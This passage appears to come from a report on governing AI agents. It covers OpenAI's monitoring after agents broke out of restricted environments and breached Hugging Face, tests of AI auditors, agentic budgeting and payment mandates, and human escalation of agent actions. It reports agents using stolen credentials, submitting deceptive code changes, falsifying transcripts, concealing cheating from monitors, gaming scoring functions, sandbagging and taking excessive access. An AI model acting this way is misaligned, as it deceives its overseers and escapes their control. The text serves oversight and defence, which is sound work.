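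People had already seen the message board, so missing monitors don't fully explain the failure. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, attributes much of it to how OpenAI divided the evidence. A researcher reading a transcript could see a model behaving oddly, security tools could register suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure engineer could see a failing service. Each view suggested a different remedy, and repairing the service looked like a solution.

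Singh argues that more monitoring can produce more records without showing how the agents' actions connect. He wants a safety team to assess the findings of researchers and security staff together before work restarts. The team would have the authority to refuse a restart and would record its reasons in writing. He compares the incident with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where, according to sociologist Diane Vaughan's study, repeatedly judging a technical problem manageable made further problems easier to accept.

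A factory could make the same mistake if its three compliance agents each reported to a different department. One might report duplicate invoices to finance, another an agent's unfamiliar login to IT, and the third a supplier's new bank account to a buyer. The agents may then find every piece of a fraud without anyone recognizing it.

### Wider monitoring and earlier intervention

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring in stages. In August it began requiring monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now also expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

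In October the company published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes a larger system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it has four layers:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
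2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigative agent examines the suspicious cases. It can read more of the agent's history, reconstruct the sequence of events and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcripts with network logs, system records and earlier incidents, and decides whether to alert a person.

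Combining different kinds of evidence in the last layer partly addresses Singh's objection, because the same person can then see both a transcript and a network alert. It doesn't determine who has the authority to stop an evaluation.

OpenAI also sends the language model a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers clear, so the company can estimate what the classifiers miss. If the classifiers clear one million sessions and the language model finds ten breaches in the 50,000 it receives, the full million probably contains about 200. The estimate leaves out any breaches that the language model also misses.

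Internal coding traffic skips the classifiers and goes straight to the language model, which now checks it at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so a long session no longer has to finish before its first review. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers all of this coding traffic, as well as every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

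Some critical alerts now pause the work automatically, and OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. A pause limits what an agent does next, but it can't undo the action that caused the alert. Preventing that action still requires a check beforehand, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its guardrail agent for Codex, on records of the July incident. Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not applied it to the evaluation.

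Monitoring may also teach agents to hide misconduct. If a company lowers an agent's reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals a breach, the agent may learn to keep the breach out of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that it has seen agents keep cheating and conceal it, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alert during training. A company that never trains models can create a similar problem by choosing the version of an agent with the fewest compliance flags, because that version may be better at avoiding detection rather than at following the rules.

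### Would the new system have worked?

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that monitoring agents' reasoning offers much practical protection. He argues that detecting a problem in one transcript is very different from raising the right alert among millions.

OpenAI tested its new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

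This result warrants caution. *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI, points out that OpenAI ran the simulation itself and has published no independent validation. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's claims about its remedies. By August, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of the behaviours involved, so success on the same incident is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. Staff also didn't stop the evaluation after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack, so thirty hours would have helped only if they had reacted differently this time.

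A live case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning and, according to The Tribune, resumed training after 11 days. This partly answers Küsters's objection, because the alert came from live work and reached someone who acted on it. But one success doesn't show how many similar cases the system misses.

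### AI analysts and the July transcripts

METR's investigators had to find out afterwards what the agents had done. Three of them had six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one transcript at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and reading them all would take one person about 65 working years.

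The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed groups of other agents. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, and the analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect others remain.

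METR also found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't clearly report that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

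A compliance agent could excuse a purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent changes a supplier's bank details without permission and writes that it has "resolved a payment issue". If the compliance agent accepts this description, it will file a reassuring report. Its instructions can require it to list the change, the permission for it and the purchasing agent's explanation separately, and to disregard approval from other agents. METR got somewhat better results by changing its own instructions, but the problems didn't disappear.

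Another difficulty was that the model chosen for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out, particularly since reading about agents that cooperated in misconduct might encourage an analysis agent to do the same. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of more than 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

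METR thinks that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Its totals for messages and participants are easier to trust than an analysis agent's account of one agent's motives, because the investigators could partly check the totals against the records. For example, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one.

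### How many breaches AI auditors catch

METR's warnings prompted Hall and Thompson (2026) to run a more controlled test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They gave AI models agent transcripts that METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled, and asked the models to find two kinds of misconduct.

Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem, but it changed the function that measured its performance so that every answer would pass. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking.

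Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. It is harder to recognise because a deliberate failure can look like an honest one. Researchers created most of the sandbagging examples artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from its recorded reasoning.

An auditor usually gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. When the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

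Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept the wording close to METR's original for a fair comparison. A company that upgrades its compliance agent's model should therefore check that the new one still performs the task.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would also be impractical for a system as large as OpenAI's, because ten million harmless sessions would produce 500,000 false alarms. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. It must have used a far more demanding threshold, so the detection rates in Hall and Thompson's study can't be applied to its alerts.

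### Estimating how common a breach is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where a company must catch nearly every breach, but very useful for measuring how common breaches are. The measurement works because a company can subtract a known rate of error from the total without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong.

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of transcripts that contain a breach. Let d be the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of all transcripts that the auditor flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

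Flagged share = p·d + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives:

Prevalence = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the auditor flags 7 percent of transcripts, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent detection rate, the prevalence of violations is (0.07 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 2.7 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

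That means about 267 of 10,000 transcripts contain a breach. The auditor catches about 213 of them and misses 53. It also flags about 487 harmless transcripts, so 70 percent of its flags are wrong. Despite these errors, the company has a reasonable estimate of the number of breaches.

Chance adds some uncertainty. With 10,000 transcripts, the 95 percent range around this estimate is about 2.0 to 3.3 percent. With 1,000 it is about 0.6 to 4.8 percent, which may be too wide to be useful.

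Errors in the assumed rates can matter more, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. When breaches are rare, the false-alarm rate is especially important:

| Actual false-alarm rate | Prevalence if the auditor flags 7% and detects 80% |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 1.4% |
| 7% | 0% |

Changing the detection rate has less effect. The estimate is 3.1 percent at a detection rate of 70 percent and 2.4 percent at 90 percent. A company should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own harmless transcripts instead of borrowing a figure from coding tests. If the auditor flags only 4 percent of transcripts, a 5 percent false-alarm rate makes the estimated prevalence negative, which usually means that the borrowed rate is wrong.

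Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels, because the false-alarm rate mostly cancels out. If the flagged share rises from 7 to 8.5 percent, the prevalence has risen by 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2 percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of 6 percent instead of 5, the estimated increase would still be about 2 points. The estimate is reliable only if the auditor's error rates stay the same. A new model, or agents that have learned to conceal breaches, can change the flagged share even if conduct stays the same.

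OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's methods for measuring how its models behave. When OpenAI examined the training of the model behind most of the July attack, its monitoring showed that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment had become more frequent as training went on. Even if some flags were mistaken, a steady rise like that would have been a reason to investigate before the evaluation began.

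A prevalence of 2.7 percent may be enough reason for the factory to rewrite the purchasing agents' instructions or lower their spending limits. But to recover money from a fraudulent supplier, the company has to find the actual payment, which the estimate doesn't identify.

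## Agentic budgeting

Lowering a spending limit reduces the damage one purchasing agent can do, but someone still has to set the factory's total budget. In agentic budgeting, AI agents prepare that decision and then track the spending. Agents also spend money on purchases and computing, so they need their own limits.

### The planning loop

McKinsey describes agentic budgeting in a few sentences and doesn't explain how the agents would work together. At the factory, the loop might run like this:

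1. Finance staff set the goals and constraints, such as planned production and the most the company can afford.
2. A budget agent reads last year's accounts, the contracts and the production plan, and proposes $1.2 million for the purchasing department. Of this, $700,000 is for parts and $500,000 is for maintenance contracts at fixed prices.
3. A scenario agent changes the assumptions. If parts cost 10 percent more than the proposal assumes, the total rises to $1.27 million. If production falls and the factory needs 15 percent fewer parts, the total drops to $1.095 million.
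4. Finance staff question the assumptions, and the finance director approves, changes or rejects the budget.
5. During the year, a reporting agent compares spending with the budget. If the forecast goes too far over, it escalates the case to the director, who may ask for a new proposal.

The questions in step 4 matter because the agents work from the company's records. The agents will miss a price rise that a supplier has mentioned only on the phone, or the board's unannounced plan to close a production line.

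### Annual budgets and rolling forecasts

An annual budget combines a forecast, a permission to spend and a target for judging managers. Companies usually write it some months before the year starts, so by the end of that year its assumptions may be more than a year old.

Rolling forecasts, which predate AI, address this problem. Finance staff update the forecast every month or quarter and add a new period at the end, so it always covers the same length of time. At the end of April, an annual budget covers only the next eight months, while a 12-month rolling forecast runs to the following April. But a rolling forecast is only a prediction and doesn't permit anyone to spend more.

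| | Annual budget | Rolling forecast | Agentic budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it changes | Once a year | Monthly or quarterly | The forecast can change daily, the budget only when a person approves |
| Who prepares it | Managers and finance staff | Finance staff | Agents |
| Who decides what to spend | Senior managers | Senior managers, separately | Senior managers |

Agents mainly save labour. A team that needs a week to update its forecast won't do so every day, but software can do it overnight, even if that software is just a spreadsheet connected to the accounts. The reason to use language models is therefore to do jobs a spreadsheet can't, such as finding a price increase in a supplier's letter or explaining why maintenance costs rose.

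### A forecast 20 percent over budget

By the end of April, the purchasing department has spent $480,000 of its $1.2 million. A straight-line forecast assumes that it will keep spending at the same rate:

$480,000 ÷ 4 × 12 = $1.44 million

The forecast is 20 percent over budget. The company requires a person to decide whenever a forecast is more than 10 percent over, which here means above $1.32 million. The reporting agent therefore escalates the case to the finance director.

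But spending may be seasonal. Suppose the factory shuts for maintenance every February and buys many of its parts early in the year. A better forecast then divides the spending so far by the share that normally falls in the first four months:

Forecast = spending so far ÷ usual share by this date

| Share of the year's spending by the end of April | Full-year forecast | Compared with the budget |
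|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (even spending) | $1.44 million | 20% over |
| 36% (lowest of the past three years) | $1.33 million | 11% over |
| 40% (middle year) | $1.20 million | On budget |
| 44% (highest of the past three years) | $1.09 million | 9% under |

The forecast crosses the 10 percent threshold if the usual share is below 36.4 percent (480,000 ÷ 1,320,000). A difference of a few percentage points in the assumed share can therefore determine whether the director hears about the problem, and three years of data aren't enough to establish which share is right.

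Unusual purchases also affect the forecast. The $480,000 includes the $48,000 payment for bearings in March, which the factory may not need to repeat. Without it, the department spent $108,000 a month. Using that rate for the remaining eight months gives a forecast of $480,000 + 8 × $108,000, or $1.344 million, which is still 12 percent over budget.

### What the director needs to see

The reporting agent should show the director both the straight-line and the seasonal forecast, because she may cut spending that the factory needs if she sees only the first, or miss a real overrun if she sees only the second. It should include the assumption behind each forecast, the figures from past years and the purchases that account for most of the difference. It should also list orders that the department has placed but not yet paid for, because the $480,000 doesn't include them.

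She also needs to know how much larger the cut will be if she waits. The department has $720,000 left for eight months, or $90,000 a month, so staying within budget means spending 25 percent less than the current $120,000 a month. If she waits until the end of June and spending continues at the current rate, only $480,000 will remain for six months, and the department will have to cut spending by a third.

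On the other hand, waiting would help her find out which forecast is right. If 40 percent of spending normally falls by April and the rest is even, the department will have spent about $660,000 by the end of June, compared with $720,000 on the straight-line forecast. She could postpone orders that aren't urgent and review the spending again at the end of June.

Finance staff should choose the forecasting method before the year begins. If the reporting agent can choose it afterwards, it can avoid an escalation by assuming a 40 percent share instead of 36 percent.

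### Ceilings on money, computing and actions

A department can stay within its annual budget while one of its agents wastes a large part of that budget. Suppose a maintenance agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and makes 30 payments of $4,900 in a month, perhaps because it has misread a stock record. Each payment is within the limit, but together they total $147,000.

A cumulative limit of $50,000 a month would stop the eleventh payment, because ten come to $49,000. But a cumulative limit alone would let the agent spend the whole $50,000 at once:

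| Limits on the agent | The most it can spend in a month | Fewest payments needed to spend $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | No maximum | 10 |
| $50,000 per month | $50,000 | 1 |
| Both | $50,000 | 10 |

With both limits, the agent needs at least ten payments to spend the full amount, so a person or a compliance agent has more chances to notice a problem.

If a cumulative limit of $50,000 resets on the first of each month, an agent can spend $50,000 on March 31 and another $50,000 on April 1. A limit on the total for the past 30 days prevents this. The company also needs a ceiling for the whole department, because ten agents with separate limits of $50,000 could together spend $500,000.

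Two payments can also exceed the budget together if the system checks them at the same time. Suppose the maintenance agent has spent $45,000 and requests two payments of $4,900. If the system checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $49,900, but together they bring it to $54,800. The system can prevent this by setting the money aside as soon as it approves the first payment, and releasing it if the payment fails.

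Limits on computing matter because an agent can run up costs without buying anything. If an agent stuck in a loop takes a step every three seconds, at five cents a step, it will spend $1,440 a day. A ceiling of 500 steps would stop it after 25 minutes and $25. A limit on the number of actions also helps when actions such as deleting a file or emailing a supplier cost almost nothing but may do harm.

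Agents need a safe way to stop when they reach a budget limit. If the maintenance agent runs out of steps after ordering a part but before recording the order, a second agent may order the same part again. A warning at 80 percent of the limit would give the first agent time to record the order or ask for more steps.

### Signed payment mandates

A company can enforce these limits in its own finance system, but a supplier or payment provider can't see them. A payment mandate is a signed digital document that sets out what an agent may pay for. Google announced the best-known design for these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

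AP2 separates permission to shop from approval of a particular purchase. For the maintenance agent, the process would be:

1. The maintenance manager signs an "open" mandate that lets the agent pay three named suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $50,000 in total. The manager signs it on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent finds filters for $4,900, and the supplier signs the details of the order.
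3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order. It contains a digital fingerprint of the order, so nobody can use it to pay for something else.
4. The supplier checks that the agent may buy these items. Separately, the company that provides the payment details checks the amount, the supplier and the total spent so far.
5. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

A person who is available at the time can instead approve the finished order directly. In either case, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in deterministic code, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere in the process.

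The limits are strict because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and classes every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious web page might still persuade the maintenance agent to buy poor filters from an approved supplier. But if the limits work, the page can't make the agent pay an unapproved supplier or spend more than $50,000.

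The cumulative limit, which caps the sum of all payments under a mandate, is harder to enforce than the others because the checker needs a record of every earlier payment under that mandate. It can check a limit on a single payment by looking at that payment alone. FARIGATE, a product that verifies AP2 mandates, records the cumulative limit as evidence but doesn't yet enforce it, according to its documentation. A company that used it without another check would let all 30 of the $4,900 payments through.

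AP2's rules on repeated payments also seem unsettled. One page lets an agent reuse an open mandate on a schedule, such as monthly for a year. To prevent double spending, another page forbids presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. The documentation also mixes units. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. A $5,000 limit in cents is 500,000, and software that read this number as dollars would allow payments 100 times too large.

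AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so it doesn't solve the problem of a production planner's request passing through two agents. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing scheme, also claims that AP2 doesn't record who approved a mandate or which policy permitted the payment. BIAN has an interest in finding gaps and uses terms from an older version of AP2. The current version does let companies combine signed mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't specify how long they must keep them. A company would still need its own action log to explain why the maintenance agent wanted the filters.

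Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which is developing it together with a related framework from Mastercard. The alliance announced this on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Three months later, Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for AI agents, found early pilots and many named partners but no verified use in live business outside the project.

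### An agent in charge of another agent's prices

Two experiments show how agents handle financial decisions, though neither tests the whole planning loop.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss.

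For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Cash set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, it said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item could be priced at a margin below 50 percent.

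After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds can cost more than the discounts they replace. If a shop sells a $15 item and usually gives a $3 discount, one full refund costs as much as five discounts. Cutting discounts from 100 to 20 would save the shop $240, but if refunds rose from 10 to 30, the extra refunds would cost $300. Anthropic published how much discounts and refunds changed at its own shop but not the underlying numbers, so the net effect there is unknown.

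The shop became more successful, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. The company had also switched to newer models, let Claudius see what each item had cost, and given it a way to collect payment before ordering. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

A simple procedure helped more than the supervisor. Before quoting a price or delivery time, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic compares the procedure to checklists that help employees avoid common mistakes.

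Anthropic says Cash was weak partly because it used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job.

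Cash also made mistakes in its reports. In one message, it compared revenue of $2,649.20 with a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is small, but a reporting agent can avoid such errors by taking every total from ordinary software.

On some nights the two agents chatted until morning, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions. A limit on the number of messages would also have ended them, whatever the topic.

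Project Vend mostly tested control over prices and favours to customers. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. The results therefore don't show whether one agent can safely approve another's payments.

### AI models as chief financial officers

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a model manages a company's finances for 132 months (11 years). If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score depends on the company's final value and remaining cash, and on how much the model used its tools.

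Each month the model can make up to 20 requests for information. It can check the cash balance, read past records, study the market or ask for a cash forecast based on assumptions it supplies. The model then takes one action: it closes the books, asks for outside money or does nothing.

Closing the books gives it an accurate account of profits and debts, but uses up the month's action. Raising money is uncertain and slow. The chance of success is:

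P(success) = market conditions × company condition

Both factors are between 0 and 1. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.5, and the model requests $1 million. It has a 30 percent chance of getting any money, and if it succeeds, it receives between 70 and 100 percent of the amount. The request therefore yields $255,000 on average (0.3 × 0.85 × $1 million). The money arrives one to six months later. A company with $500,000 that loses $100,000 a month can run out before then, so the model has to make the request before the balance looks low.

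Loans are easier to get than money from new shareholders, but they add interest and repayments to the company's later costs. The model receives the interest rate only when the money arrives.

Across eleven models, the company survived all 132 months in only 16 percent of runs. If the risk had been constant, this would mean a 1.4 percent chance of failure each month, and about 85 percent of the companies would have survived the first year. A one-year trial of such an agent could therefore look fairly successful. The largest models weren't reliably better. One with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better than a related one with 397 billion.

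The simulation doesn't let a model close the books and negotiate a loan in the same month, as a real finance department can. Two experts in corporate finance checked that the simulated accounts were consistent and changed realistically, but their check doesn't remove this restriction. The models also worked alone, whereas in agentic budgeting finance staff question the forecasts and make the decisions. The result is a good reason not to let an agent run a company's finances unsupervised, but it doesn't measure how useful the same agent would be to a finance director who checks its proposals.

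The test also doesn't cover ordinary departmental budgets. Han and colleagues reviewed six earlier financial tests, which covered trading, investment, research and financial reasoning. None required a model to divide limited resources within a company, so a high score on one of them is weak evidence that a model can plan the factory's purchases.

### Padded requests and gamed targets

Managers have long asked for more than they need when they expect a cut, and budget agents may do the same if their instructions reward a well-funded department. If finance staff routinely cut every request by 10 percent, a department that needs $1.2 million can get it by asking for about $1.33 million. Neither experiment measured this, because neither had departments competing for a budget. But about eight in nine of Claudius's requests to Cash succeeded, which shows how a lenient supervisor can make asking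 worthwhile.

Finance staff can make it harder to pad a budget request by requiring a quantity, a price and a source for every line. They can also compare past requests with actual spending, but a department that fears losing unused money may spend it before the budget year ends, which makes the padded request look accurate. An AI agent could do this quickly by placing hundreds of small orders in an afternoon. A compliance agent can look for such a rush, and finance staff can ask whether the department needed what it bought.

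Project Vend also shows why a single target can mislead. Anyone who judged Cash on discounts alone would have seen a great success and missed the extra refunds. The purchasing agent could similarly keep its spending forecast below the threshold by delaying invoices until January or postponing necessary maintenance. The company should track the total cost of concessions, and count unpaid orders and overdue maintenance alongside spending. The agent being measured shouldn't be able to edit these figures.

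### When every forecast has the same error

If several departments use the same model, they may all underestimate inflation at once. Shared errors matter for budgets because independent mistakes partly cancel out when a company adds its forecasts together, while shared ones don't. For n departments of equal size, each with a typical error of σ and a correlation of r between their errors, the typical error in the total is:

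σ(total) = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose ten departments each have a budget of $1.2 million and a typical forecast error of $60,000, or 5 percent:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the $12 million total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $190,000 (1.6%) |
| 0.5 | $445,000 (3.7%) |
| 1 | $600,000 (5%) |

A company that assumes forecast errors are independent may think a $200,000 reserve is enough. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is more than twice the reserve. A second scenario agent that uses the same model may not reveal the problem. Finance staff can instead set shared assumptions such as inflation themselves, test what happens if those assumptions are wrong, and compare the agents' forecasts with a simple straight-line forecast.

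### Budgets that change too often

Agents can revise a budget every night, but managers can't hire people or sign contracts on that schedule. Suppose a supplier offers an 8 percent discount on $300,000 of parts if the factory commits to buying them for a year. A manager whose budget might shrink next week can't safely accept, so the factory misses out on saving $24,000.

Many of the revisions would also be due to chance. If the purchasing department spends $20,000 more than planned in January, a straight-line forecast for the year rises by $240,000. The same overspend in November raises it by about $22,000. A fixed 10 percent threshold will produce more false alarms early in the year. The company could set the threshold at 25 percent in January and lower it as the year goes on.

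It can also keep the forecast separate from the budget. The reporting agent updates the forecast every night, but the department's budget changes only at a quarterly review or when the finance director approves an exception. Money that a manager has committed under a contract stays in the budget until the contract ends.

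## When people must decide: escalation and reviewers' time

The factory's finance director reviews the purchasing budget once a quarter, but the purchasing director may have to approve payments all day. If she can check only some of them properly, the company has to decide which ones to send her and at what point in the agent's work.

### Four places for a person

| Form of review | What the person does | Main weakness |
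|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or refuses every order, payment or command | Constant interruptions |
| Approving a plan | Reads the proposed steps before the agent starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Handling exceptions | Decides only the cases that automatic checks escalate | Harmful actions that the checks allow never reach the person |
| Reviewing samples afterwards | Reads a selection of finished work | Any harm has already happened |

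Approving a plan can replace a dozen smaller decisions. The purchasing director might approve a plan to compare three quotations, order 150 bearings from the cheapest approved supplier and pay within 30 days. The guardrail agent has to compare each action with the plan, and a change of supplier needs a new approval. A company that sends only exceptions to people also needs someone to read a random sample of the actions its checks allowed.

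People tend to stop approving each action as they get used to an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users may have learned to trust the agent, but they may also have become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The director's approval of an agent's last 200 payments is therefore a poor reason on its own to raise the agent's limit, because the director may not have checked them carefully.

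### Which decisions to escalate

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval rules that sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Three more criteria cover cases that those two would miss:

| Reason to escalate | Example at the factory |
|---|---|
| Harm that nobody can undo | Deleting supplier records that have no backup |
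| Size | A $48,000 payment |
| Novelty | A first order from a supplier in a new country |
| Unclear authority | The planner asked for bearings, but the invoice includes installation advice |
| Disagreement between checks | The guardrail agent allows an order, but the critic still objects to the quantity |

Anthropic describes incidents from its own offices, and its classifier stopped all of them. One agent queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Another was handling a request for read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control.

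Missing evidence is a further reason to escalate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns "unknown" when its record of earlier steps is incomplete, so the gap doesn't count as a sign of safety.

Escalation criteria should specify amounts and actions, because "risky" means different things to different reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these simulated ones did.

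A company can also compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer would stop it, and c the cost of the review. Escalation is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose a three-minute review costs $3 and the director stops half of the bad payments she sees. A $48,000 payment is then worth escalating if the chance of losing the money is above 1 in 8,000, and a $200 order only if the chance is above 3 percent. If she stops only 13.6 percent of bad payments, the thresholds rise to about 1 in 2,200 and 11 percent. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay and the effect of each review on how carefully she reads the next.

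### One dangerous command among many

The 13.6 percent figure comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

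The testers refused 143 of the commands. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would have got past the classifier. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have helped very little, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

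Early in a session, testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic contrasts this approval rate with how users treat plans, 39 percent of which they reject. People evidently read plans more critically, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

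The study's testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to want users to accept it. It also gave no false-alarm rate for this test. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor guide to how often a purchasing director would spot a forged invoice. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so wide that these limits probably don't reverse the result for routine coding prompts.

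Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. Manual approval also doesn't cover every command, because by June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

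### When a person has the last word

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions.

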